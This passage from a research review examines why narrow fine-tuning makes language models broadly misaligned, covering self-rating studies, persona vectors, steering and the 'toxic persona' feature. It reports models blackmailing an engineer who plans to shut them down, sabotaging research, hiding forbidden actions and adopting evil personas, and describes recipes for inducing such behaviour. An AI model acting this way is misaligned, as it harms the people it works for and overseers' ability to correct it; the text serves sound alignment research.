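In the self-signalling example, Bayes' rule gave the probability the bookkeeper assigned to being dishonest. The same calculation gives the weight the network puts on a malicious Assistant in the character inference version, and the model's estimate of its own malice in the self-description version. Both versions therefore predict broad misalignment when the model is trained to write insecure code that nobody asked for, and very little when the user wants the code for a security class. The resemblance to the human theory is no reason to prefer either version.

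Hao and Ho's result does not settle the matter either. Marks and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a model learned statements such as "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German", and then responded in German when told to be Pangolin. They count such statements as another kind of evidence about a character. On that reading, the model that learned "I am my weights" also only learned which character to write.

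Another part of the human theory may not carry over to language models at all. In Bodner and Prelec's model, a person's belief about her own character affects her conduct only because she wants good news about that character. A network that predicts text needs no such motive. If it predicts that the Assistant will answer maliciously 38% of the time, it will write malicious answers about 38% of the time. Fine-tuned models are not pure predictors, but to the extent that they still work this way, predicting a worse character for the Assistant directly produces worse answers.

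### Where the comparison with people breaks down

In a typical human experiment, a person does or recalls one bad act, but Betley and colleagues trained on 6,000 examples. Even the fairly short run on 8,000 stories about bees and crows updated the weights 250 times. Studies of single acts are therefore poor evidence about training, and may even be misleading about the direction of its effects. In the self-signalling example, the bookkeeper had more reason to behave well after one lapse and less after four.

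The model also does not commit the bad acts during this kind of training. The insecure code is already in the examples, and training makes the network more likely to produce it. According to Bem's theory, a programmer whose employer made her copy out 6,000 faulty programs would learn almost nothing about her own character. This weakens the parallel between self-description and the human case, but matters less for character inference, which needs only evidence about what the Assistant writes. Training that rewards a model for its own answers, as when Claude learned to cheat on coding tasks, is closer to the human experiments.

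Guilt and concern for reputation may account for much of what people do after a bad act, but nobody has shown that either has a counterpart in fine-tuning. AI assistants do express distress, and Marks and colleagues suggest that this is because the network predicts that a human in the Assistant's position would express it. But a model that writes distressed sentences will not necessarily make amends. This weakens the analogy, because the human averages combine the effects of these motives with any effect of self-concept, and we can't use them to work out what an agent without guilt would do.

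The bookkeeper also had a self and a lifetime of remembered conduct before she padded the claim, whereas the assistant is itself a product of training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and describes the view that developers shape the assistant out of fragments of many speakers. GPT-4o gained its good character through much the same kind of training that later spoiled it. People tend to assume that their true self is good, which may protect their self-concept from one bad act. If a model has no such protection, people's resistance to a bad self-image is a poor guide to how easily a model's self-image would change.

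The most damaging mismatch is in the direction of the effect. After a bad act, people on average behave slightly better, or perhaps no differently, while emergently misaligned models behave worse. The general evidence on moral spillover therefore tends to count against using it to explain emergent misalignment. The analogy has to rest on narrower findings, such as that people who thought about a past misdeed in terms of their values were more dishonest, or that teenagers who had come to see themselves as delinquent went on to offend.

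### Habit and long-held roles

Fine-tuning may be more like forming a habit. Habits grow through repetition and don't require a free choice or any change in self-concept. But they usually stay close to the situations where they formed, as the lies about jars of pennies may have done. Habit could explain why a model keeps writing insecure code, and perhaps why the model that Dubiński and colleagues trained misbehaved mainly when it had to format its answers as Python. It does not explain why a model would praise Nazis in ordinary conversation.

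A long-held role looks like a better comparison. Suppose the bookkeeper joins a crooked firm and spends three years writing misleading letters to customers because her job requires it. She has no single lapse to regret, and may gradually adopt the outlook that goes with the work. This would match narrow training in its repetition, its lack of free choice and the direction of the change. Experiments that last a few minutes can't test it. The delinquent teenagers are the nearest human evidence, but they had also acquired delinquent friends.

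A language model, like a person, can play a role without changing much. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared role-play with emergent misalignment using truth probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. On their scale, 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. Fine-tuning a Llama model on 300 answers in the voice of a historical figure such as Darwin made it speak convincingly in character, but raised the scores of false beliefs from that person's era by only 0.05. In an emergently misaligned version of the same model, the scores of false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

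The misaligned model also stood by false claims 56% of the time when challenged, compared with 14% for the role-players. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to involve more than acting a part. But the two groups of statements were very different, and the probes may respond to how plausible a statement sounds in context. The change was also in how the model represents history, which is different from how it represents itself.

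A habit trained under one role may spread further when that role is closer to the model's usual character. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained 120 models to do things like mention goblins or agree with wrong answers, each under a fixed instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant." Habits spread more to other instructions when the training instruction produced internal activity closer to the model's default state. The correlation was 0.72 in one model family and 0.59 in another.

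Zhao and colleagues then intervened by training a model to respond under a "playful" instruction as it does by default, before training it to flatter users under that instruction. Without the first step, flattery was 26 percentage points more common under the playful instruction than under others. With it, the gap was under 6 points. Matching the playful responses to another character, such as an angel, narrowed the gap less, to between 11 and 14 points. This supports the idea that training spreads furthest when it alters the character the model plays by default, but the evidence concerns flattery and goblins, which are very different from praising Nazis.

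## What models say about themselves after narrow training

If narrow training changes a model's representation of itself, the change may show in its answers to questions about itself. Researchers were already asking models such questions a month before the insecure-code paper came out.

### Habits the training data never named

In January 2025, Betley, Bao and colleagues published *Tell me about yourself*, the gambling study that led them to try insecure code. It also covered models trained to write insecure code and models trained on a game called "Make Me Say", in which the model tries to get the other person to say a secret word, such as "ring", without saying it first. Researchers call a model's ability to describe habits that its training never named behavioural self-awareness.

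The tests are more modest than the term "behavioral self-awareness" suggests. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the study on open models, asking for one-word replies to questions like "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The answers matched the training 100% of the time for gambles, about 85% for insecure code, and between 56% and 72% for the word game.

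A tiny adjustment to a single layer of the network was enough to produce these answers. A change that simple may only make the model more likely to produce anything related to risk, including both the risky gamble and the word "risk". The model would then describe itself correctly without inferring anything from its own choices.

The models' self-knowledge was also narrow. When Bozoukov and colleagues took the internal change that made one model describe itself as risk-seeking and applied it to questions about code, only about 20% of the answers described the code as insecure. They suggest that models may adopt separate "self-aware personas" for separate contexts. A model can learn that it writes insecure code without representing itself as bad, just as a bookkeeper can conclude that she cheats on her expenses without concluding anything broader about herself.

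### Self-ratings before and after misalignment

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, looked for the broader conclusion. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or the 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then tried to repair each misaligned model by retraining it on correct answers to the same trivia questions or on secure code.

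The researchers measured conduct by giving each model 320 prompts designed to draw out insults, stereotypes, dangerous advice and the like. They collected ten answers to each prompt and kept only the most harmful one, so the scores reflect how badly a model can behave rather than how it usually behaves.

The models also rated themselves on six pairs of opposites, such as good or evil and honest or dishonest, in four ways:

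- choosing one of the two words
- giving a number from 0 to 10
- scoring how well a statement such as "I am honest rather than dishonest" described them
- answering an unrelated question after reading a rule such as "Harmless agents always answer in French" and "Harmful agents always answer in German", so that the choice of language served as the rating

The table shows average scores from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The self-ratings combine all six pairs and all four methods.

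| Model and training data | Harm, original | Harm, after bad data | Harm, after repair | Self-rating, original | Self-rating, after bad data | Self-rating, after repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, trivia | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, trivia | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, trivia | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
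| GPT-4.1, code | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, code | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, code | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

All six misaligned models gave themselves worse ratings than the original models gave themselves. This is good evidence for a version of the first link, because the questions were about general character, while the training data was about trivia or code. Across all 15 models, harm and self-ratings correlated at 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues suggest using self-ratings as an early warning alongside tests of behavior.

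The correlation is less impressive than it looks because the researchers deliberately made some of the models bad, and any two measures that bad data raises will be correlated across such a group. Among the six repaired models alone, the correlation calculated from the table is only about 0.4, though six models are too few to conclude much.

The repaired models are the most informative part of the study. Training on correct trivia answers reversed about 91% of the rise in nano's self-rating but only 20% of the rise in its harmfulness. For mini, the figures were about 63% and 15%. Both models had mostly returned to describing themselves as good but still gave very harmful answers. Vaugrante and colleagues themselves report this gap in the smaller models. The mini model trained on code showed the opposite mismatch, with much better conduct but no improvement in its self-rating.

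In the small trivia models, restoring the self-ratings did not restore most of the good conduct, as it should have if the ratings measured whatever caused the bad conduct. We would expect this result if the bad self-description was a by-product of the training. The self-concept hypothesis could still be true if the ratings are a poor measure of the model's real self-concept, but then the higher ratings after bad training are also weak evidence for it.

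There is also a simpler explanation for the trivia results. A model trained to give wrong answers to 800 short questions may also give a wrong answer to "Do you consider yourself harmless or harmful?" For the original model the right answer is "harmless", so the wrong one is "harmful". Later training on correct answers would reverse this without necessarily changing anything else.

Several details fit this explanation. The trivia models rated themselves worst when they had to choose between two words and least badly when they gave a number. In hypothetical scenarios with a good and a bad option, they chose the bad option 90% of the time, compared with 23% for the code models. The smaller models' self-ratings recovered, but their conduct didn't. It would help to know whether the same models call Gandhi evil. But a habit of giving wrong answers can't easily explain why the code models rated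 themselves worse.

### Introspection or a learned description

Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine whether the models were examining themselves, because they recorded only the models' outputs. Fine-tuning on bad data may teach a model to describe itself as bad, just as it teaches other behaviours. They still think the results suggest that the models keep some consistent internal record of how they behave, since the models' self-ratings worsened and recovered along with their behaviour.

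The persona selection model predicts the same pattern without any such record. If training makes the network write as a malicious character, that character may well admit to being malicious when asked. If later training brings back the good character, the self-rating improves too.

The self-concept hypothesis doesn't require introspection. People can get ideas about themselves from their parents or a school report, and those ideas can still affect what they do. Similarly, a learned self-description would be enough if the model acted on it when answering other questions, but even accurate self-ratings can't establish that it does.

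### Models that misbehave and describe themselves as good

How well a model's self-description matches its conduct depends heavily on the training data. Weckauff and colleagues found that Qwen models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the description of a well-behaved AI even though they misbehaved. Models trained on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice or bad medical advice chose the description of a misaligned AI 96% to 100% of the time. The researchers call the first group "inverted-persona" models and the second "coherent-persona" models.

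The same division appeared when they showed each model one of its own answers next to an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The finance model picked its own very harmful answers 99% of the time. The insecure-code model picked its own very harmful answers only 14% of the time, although it picked its harmless ones 97% of the time. A Llama model trained on the same six datasets showed the same division, a little less sharply.

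An inverted-persona model's description of itself might be accurate. The insecure-code model gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries to 65% of the questions. A model with a 10% chance of answering harmfully on each try would get the same result, and it would be correct to say that it more closely resembles a well-behaved AI. But this can't easily explain all of the difference in how the models identified, because the security and legal models reached 97% and 92%, about as high as the three models that identified as misaligned.

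The descriptions may also have favoured some models over others. One of the misaligned descriptions was of an AI that considers gender equality unnecessary, which has little to do with faulty code. On the more general self-ratings, the inverted-persona models rated themselves at 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. So the same model could rate itself as somewhat misaligned and still choose the good description every time. Such a model's self-concept is hard to determine if the answer changes with the form of the question.

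Weckauff and colleagues also report preliminary internal measurements in which harmful conduct and self-rating appeared largely independent. If that holds up, training can change one without much changing the other.

Ordinary models also seem to have little knowledge of themselves in particular. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports nine evaluations in which models asked about their own behaviour mostly described AI assistants in general. Asking a model about "you" made its predictions more flattering but no more specific to that model. The most advanced models tested did no better.

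When inverted-persona models describe themselves, they may be repeating what they learned about AI assistants before the bad training, much as an accountant might answer a questionnaire about honesty by saying what accountants are generally like. These answers may have nothing to do with how the models produce their other outputs.

### Training a model on descriptions of itself

A better test is to change what a model says about itself and see whether its behavior changes to match. Hao and Ho made the cleanest attempt so far, but they tested only hypothetical choices and self-descriptions without moral content.

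Weckauff and colleagues induced emergent misalignment by training models on bad advice about money, medicine or sport. Either before or after this, they also trained the models on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious and to have feelings. When the claims came first, the models ended up rating themselves as more misaligned than models trained on the bad advice alone, but behaved almost the same way.

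When training on claims to be conscious followed the bad advice, both the model's conduct and its self-ratings improved. Control examples in which the assistant denied being conscious reduced harmful answers by about as much, so the improvement does not clearly support the hypothesis. In both datasets the assistant talks about itself explicitly as an AI, and the researchers suggest that this may have strengthened the standard assistant character. If so, the particular claim about consciousness would hardly matter. A third set of examples, in which the assistant claims to be able to reflect on its own behaviour, did not have the same effect as the denials, so extra training alone was not enough.

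According to *Strangers to Themselves*, training models on records of their own behaviour made their self-descriptions more accurate only in narrow areas, and it also changed the behaviour they were supposed to describe. The models could have learned to imitate the behaviour in the records without learning anything about themselves, so the change doesn't show that a self-concept affects conduct.

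### Teaching a model ideals

The largest effects on behavior come from Anthropic's attempts to make Claude better. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas. In one, the model is working as an email agent and learns that a man is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Other dilemmas give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

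Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced its rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the researchers used answers in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values. The correct action was the same in both sets of examples, so the added reasoning evidently had a large effect.

A much smaller dataset worked even better. In each example, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks Claude for advice. One user designs security for a power grid and wants to let automated defences act without human approval more often. Claude discusses the risks but declines to name a threshold, because the people responsible for the grid should decide. Training on this advice reduced the rate of bad behaviour on the fictional dilemmas to about zero. The rate was 19% when the researchers left out the step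 in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act.

This is nearly the reverse of emergent misalignment, because narrow training on good advice improved the model's conduct in a quite different setting, where it had to act for itself and could use tools. The model also did better on a broader automated audit of its behaviour than models trained directly on the dilemmas.

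The advice concerns the user's problem, however, not the model itself, and no one tells the model that it is honest or that it respects human oversight. Character inference can easily explain the result, since a thoughtful adviser probably would not blackmail an engineer. It could also be that the model learned to reason better about ethics. Similarly, a newspaper columnist who answers thousands of letters about other people's dilemmas might become more scrupulous because she comes to see herself as principled, or because she has had so much practice at spotting what is wrong with a tempting plan.

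The documents about Claude's constitution concern the model itself, though in the third person. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write imitation blog posts, podcast transcripts and other texts that discuss the constitution, and trained models on them before any chat training. The best version, which also included stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less.

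That reduction can't all be due to self-description, because the documents also contain a lot of ethical argument and the stories are often about other AIs. When the researchers compared kinds of document, those that imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution in an open-ended way worked better than those that described Claude as an AI that follows the constitution. If the effect came from telling the model what it is like, one might have expected the opposite.

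Training on stories about fictional AIs reduced misaligned behaviour even without the constitution documents. The researchers chose the stories to change the network's expectations about AI characters other than Claude. The result fits character inference well but is hard to explain by self-description, unless the model treats every well-behaved fictional AI as a description of itself.

About 12,000 more stories showed characters with good "mental health", who set boundaries and handled self-criticism calmly. Adding them reduced bad behaviour further, by a factor of 1.3 to 3. These stories describe a character's inner life and come closest to teaching a healthy self-concept, but the researchers think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

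One of the successful changes was unrelated to character. During training that rewarded Claude for handling harmful requests well, the researchers added more varied instructions and descriptions of software tools that the task didn't need. Claude's behaviour on the dilemmas improved faster. In this case, the model had probably just learned to apply its existing good conduct in settings that looked more like the test.

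### Whether the model treats Claude as itself

Two smaller results in the same study relate more directly to self-concept. In the research-sabotage dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often when the AI in the scenario was named Claude, and much more often when it had another name. The model's safety training seems tied partly to a character called Claude rather than to everything the network writes as an AI.

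The researchers also asked models about their values in two ways, "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The two sets of answers still differed after training on the constitution, and the gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the model had not fully attached to the Claude persona. These models apparently learned some things about Claude without applying them to themselves.

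This may be one reason character training has a mixed record. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic has applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Yet Lindsey lists cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to hide forbidden actions, among the recent conduct of Claude and other AI systems.

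The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and highlighted those that generalized best, and also report failures of the kind Lindsey describes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained directly on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. Lindsey summarizes experience without giving figures, so we can't tell from the statement how often the narrow outcome occurs.

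If narrow outcomes are common, a model's character is harder to improve than emergent misalignment might suggest. Training on only 800 wrong trivia answers made GPT-4.1 broadly harmful, while training on hundreds of millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of constitution documents and stories still left a blackmail rate of 19%. The comparison is rough because the models were different and the blackmail test is designed to tempt the model to do wrong. Still, if a model's self-concept affects all of its conduct, it should spread good behavior as well as bad, and descriptions of a good Claude have not reliably had that effect.

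## Character representations inside the model

Self-ratings are a weak test of the self-concept hypothesis. Researchers can also measure the network's internal activity while it answers, and change that activity to see whether the answers change. These experiments give good evidence that narrow training strengthens representations of bad characters, but it is much less clear whether any of these representations is of the model itself.

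### Finding a direction and adding it back

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word the model reads or writes. In one Qwen model, the list has 5,120 numbers. A persona direction is a pattern in that list that grows stronger when the model writes as a particular kind of character.

A widely used recipe for finding one comes from Chen, Arditi and colleagues, who published it in 2025 under the name "persona vectors". Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the steps:

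1. Write one instruction that asks for a trait, such as evil, and another that asks for its opposite, and have the model produce answers under each.
2. Have a second model score the answers, and keep only the coherent ones that fit their instruction.
3. Average the activations in one layer over each set of answers.
4. Subtract one average from the other. The difference is the persona vector.
5. Add a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model answers new, neutral questions, and score those answers for the trait. Researchers call this steering.

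Suppose the list had only two numbers, which average 3.0 and 5.2 in the evil answers and 1.0 and 5.0 in the harmless ones. The persona vector is the difference, (2.0, 0.2). Adding twice that vector to activations of (1.1, 4.9) gives (5.1, 5.3), which the next layer processes as if the model were already writing something very evil. Subtracting the vector should have the opposite effect.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the recipe needs only a plain-language description of the trait, so it takes little work. But the vector picks up every average difference between the two sets of answers. If the evil answers are also more theatrical, the vector will partly represent theatricality. The researchers also have to decide in advance which trait to look for.

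### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for what had changed in misaligned models without choosing a trait first. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few patterns in a large dictionary. Their dictionary had 2.1 million patterns, known as features, and used only 64 of them for any one word. The features come without labels, so researchers work out what each one means afterwards, mainly by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

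The team fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong advice in one of eight subjects, such as health, law or car maintenance. They compared each copy's activations with the original model's on 44 test questions and picked the 1,000 features whose activations had risen most on average. Then they added these features to the original GPT-4o, one at a time, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.

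The strongest of these features is called the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain. When a user offered it one wish, for example, it responded with a wish for control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the feature from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. In the main comparison, the increase in the feature's activation was also enough to distinguish all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones.

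Wang and colleagues have several reasons for thinking that the feature represents a kind of character. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious people, such as German airmen joking about the houses they had fired on. In chats, it is strongly active on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules, and especially on those that tell the model to become someone else. It is more active on a random jailbreak of this kind than on a random jailbreak of another kind about 93% of the time.

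Most of the other nine features concern sarcasm, satire or fiction, and they cause different kinds of bad behaviour. Adding the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas adding one of the sarcasm features did. The sarcasm features were more active in models trained on blatantly wrong advice than in models trained on subtly wrong advice, and the first group also gave more absurd answers. A misaligned GPT-4o therefore seems to combine several bad characters, in proportions that depend on its training data.

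Another test by the team helps explain why training would strengthen such a feature. They added the toxic persona to the original GPT-4o and measured how well the model predicted the training examples. Its predictions improved on all the bad-advice datasets and got worse on almost all the good-advice ones. Training can therefore reduce the model's error by strengthening a pattern it already has, which is a concrete version of Evans's suggestion that malice makes insecure code more likely.

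The feature's activity doesn't exactly match the model's behavior. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already much more active, but the models gave no misaligned answers. Mild misalignment appeared only when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. Briefly training an insecure-code model on correct health advice reduced its misaligned answers to 0.5%, but the feature stayed above its original level. Perhaps misaligned answers appear only when the feature passes some threshold, or when other features change along with it.

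### Single features in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models. They trained one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and another on good advice in the same subject. Comparing the two copies removes changes that come only from learning to talk about the subject.

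The features that rose included jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. Those that fell included refusals, safety guidance, empathetic language and the assistant's identity. Most of the 200 features that moved furthest in each direction had no obvious connection with alignment, so the researchers used the features' descriptions to choose about 30 promising ones per model and tested them by steering. About 20% of the tested features produced misalignment.

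| Model | Misaligned answers, best single feature | Misaligned answers, worst fine-tuned copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 27% |

The 62% came from a feature that responds to attempts to put the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. With that feature added, Gemma 3 called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, though it sometimes described them as hypothetical.

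These figures slightly overstate the effect of steering, because the researchers tried many features and strengths and reported the best result. But when they ran a similar search on random features in three of the models, the best coherent result averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2% to 5% for the features they had chosen by meaning. So the misalignment doesn't come from just any disturbance to the network.

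The features that training had strengthened most were not especially good at causing misalignment. How much misalignment a feature caused when added also did not predict how much subtracting it removed. One Gemma 3 feature responds to science fiction about artificial intelligence and dystopias. Adding it produced misaligned answers only 4% of the time, but subtracting it from the model trained on bad medical advice reduced the rate from 35% to 4%. Subtracting the jailbreak feature, which caused far more misalignment when added, reduced the rate to 5%.

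### Representations that predate the fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues built their dictionary from GPT-4o's activations before any chat training, and Vetter and colleagues used existing dictionaries. Their methods could find old features that had grown stronger but could have missed new ones.

Still, other evidence suggests that the important representations existed before the narrow training. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. A score carries far less information than a written example of bad advice, so if scores are enough to make a model broadly malicious, the model probably already had some representation of malice.

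Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced the representations back more directly, using 17 snapshots that the developers of OLMo-3 7B saved during pretraining. A model at that stage doesn't reliably follow chat instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex who meant to cause harm and had the model continue passages about what Alex would do if, for instance, he found his neighbour's wallet.

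Researchers could extract a working "evil" vector after only 0.22% of pretraining, long before the network had learned to be an assistant. Vectors from early snapshots also made the finished chat model's answers more evil. The direction shifted over time, and the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). In a second model, Apertus 8B, evil vectors from most of pretraining had almost no effect on the chat version, so the result for evil, the most relevant trait, may not hold across models.

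*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) removed a weakness of the usual method by keeping the text constant. Qwen2.5-14B generated an answer under a neutral instruction, then processed that answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical both times, any difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker.

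Nadaf did this for four subjects and found a small set of directions for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sets overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random sets. The directions they shared overlapped by only 0.18 with a similar set for writing style. So before any bad training, this model already had a fairly general way of representing a reckless speaker, whether the subject was code or sport. The model had already been through chat training, and Nadaf leaves open whether that or pretraining created the representation.

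### What steering proves

Researchers can make a well-behaved model recommend crimes by adding a certain direction to it, while random directions have no such effect. This shows that the direction can cause the conduct, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between self-ratings and harm. It doesn't show that fine-tuning produces the conduct in the same way, because the same conduct can have different causes.

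Subtracting a direction from a misaligned model is a closer test of what training did, but it can also mislead. Vetter and colleagues reduced the share of Gemma 2's answers that were misaligned from 27.5% to 1.25% by strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty. The model probably didn't become malicious because it hedged too little, since an intervention can counteract the effect of a change without reversing the change itself.

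Nadaf ran a more demanding test by removing the reckless-speaker directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. After training on bad data without this intervention, 27.7% of answers were misaligned. With the directions removed, none of 2,100 answers were misaligned, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the reckless-speaker directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, depending on how strongly they were added.

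This is the best evidence that training needs a particular representation of character to cause broad misalignment, but the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour. Its score for giving bad advice in the training subject fell from 0.90 to zero. The hypothesis is about how narrow bad behaviour spreads, and because the model never learned that behaviour, the result doesn't establish whether blocking the directions would have stopped it from spreading. Nadaf acknowledges that the procedure may have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character.

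Timing also matters, since misalignment fell by only 36% when Nadaf removed the directions from a model that was already misaligned. The remaining misalignment may not depend on these directions, or removing them at that stage may be a weaker intervention. Preventing certain weights from changing along the same directions during training left the misalignment rate unchanged at about 27%. Training can apparently change the activity along a direction by altering other weights.

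Training can also instill a trait despite attempts to block it. Nadaf cites an attempt by Chen and colleagues to penalize movement along a trait direction, which failed because the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. In another experiment that Nadaf cites, Drake and Eberstadt steered a smaller Qwen model away from a bad persona throughout fine-tuning, and misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They suggest that the training compensated for the steering. If so, a known persona direction may be only one of several routes by which training produces broad misalignment.

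### Bad characters and bad advice

If training works by activating a bad character, examples that display such a character should cause more misalignment than examples that are merely wrong. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on a Llama and a Qwen model in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-5 answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an "evil assistant", then trained copies of the models on these answers, using 6,000 per subject. For comparison, they trained other copies on the incorrect advice that Wang and colleagues had used.

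The copies trained on evil answers became far more misaligned than those trained on incorrect advice, whose misalignment scores were close to zero. The evil copies kept their scores on a general knowledge test, while the others' scores fell somewhat. Su and colleagues conclude that character drives emergent misalignment more than wrong content does.

The comparison is too uneven to support that. The team instructed GPT-5 to show overt malice and focus on causing suffering, so the evil answers were more harmful, more blatant and more expressive of character than the incorrect ones. Almost any theory predicts that openly malicious examples will produce more malice. The incorrect advice also had strangely little effect, given that it made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. The team did find that data which pushed activations further along an evil persona vector was associated with more evil behaviour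 afterwards, but they describe this evidence as correlational.

The other two characters are more informative because they show that traits other than malice also spread. Copies trained to flatter users or make things up in one subject did the same in other subjects. An explanation that relied on something like moral self-condemnation would therefore be too narrow.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activates the harmful features. They found fan-site pages about villains, stories of domination and abuse, sarcastic commentary and angry opinion pieces. For each of three features, they selected 1,000 suitable pages and had a model write a question for each page that its text could answer. They then trained models to reply to each question with the page's text.

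This produced very little misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time. Some of the Llama copies were incoherent about 80% of the time. The team then had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Training on 1,000 of these made Gemma 3 misaligned 10.4% of the time, with under 10% of its answers incoherent. Gemma 2 reached 10.8% when trained on material that came from Gemma 3's feature.

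The subject matter contributed too. New questions and answers based on random web pages produced only 4.0% misalignment in Gemma 3 under the same training settings. But villainous content alone was not enough, even when it was the assistant's own reply. Wang and colleagues found something similar with vulnerable code and wrong answers written by people, which barely activated the toxic persona. After they excluded incoherent models, fewer than 1% of the answers were misaligned.

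Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning binds a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role rather than teaching a new one. A page from a fan site doesn't read like anything an assistant would write, so the network may learn to reproduce it as an odd document and learn little about the assistant. A fluent, harmful answer to a user's question is better evidence of what the assistant is like.

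A more mundane explanation is that web prose is so unlike a chat model's usual output that training on it damages the model before it can take on any character. The answers GPT-4o mini wrote were also new text, and may have been more directly harmful than the pages they were based on. Vetter and colleagues can't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from the effect of machine-written phrasing. They propose trying instructions and answers written by people.

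### Whose character the directions represent

Steering shows that models use their representations of character to produce answers, which is one condition for a self-concept. It provides much less evidence about whether those representations are about the assistant in particular and separable from the model's representations of other characters.

Two results suggest that the harmful directions represent types of character in general. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built their vectors from third-person stories about Alex, but the vectors also changed what the chat model said in the first person. The toxic persona direction in GPT-4o activates on quotations from wartime airmen. Both results are much easier to explain if the directions encode knowledge of what bad people are like, which the network can apply to anyone, than if they encode the network's beliefs about itself.

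Nadaf's directions come a little closer to a self-concept, since they represent whoever is speaking at the moment. They also overlapped considerably with the model's assistant direction (cosine 0.57). That direction comes from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which describes the default assistant as a character that models can drift away from. G. explains that it is the direction along which a chat model's personas differ most. Because of the overlap, Nadaf repeated the experiment but removed only the part of the reckless-speaker directions that was orthogonal to the assistant direction. Broad misalignment still fell to zero, so the effect did not depend on the overlap.

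*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) also found that a direction that makes a persona more compliant has little in common with the assistant direction, with cosines of 0.10 in a Llama model and 0.13 in a Qwen model. A model's character can evidently change in important ways without moving much along the assistant direction.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a December 2025 follow-up to the toxic persona study, offers the best candidate for a representation specific to the assistant. It examined the features that training on bad advice had weakened. The feature with the largest drop is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and slightly active on "ChatGPT" and on "you" in a user's message. Restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the fine-tuned models and left their answers coherent.

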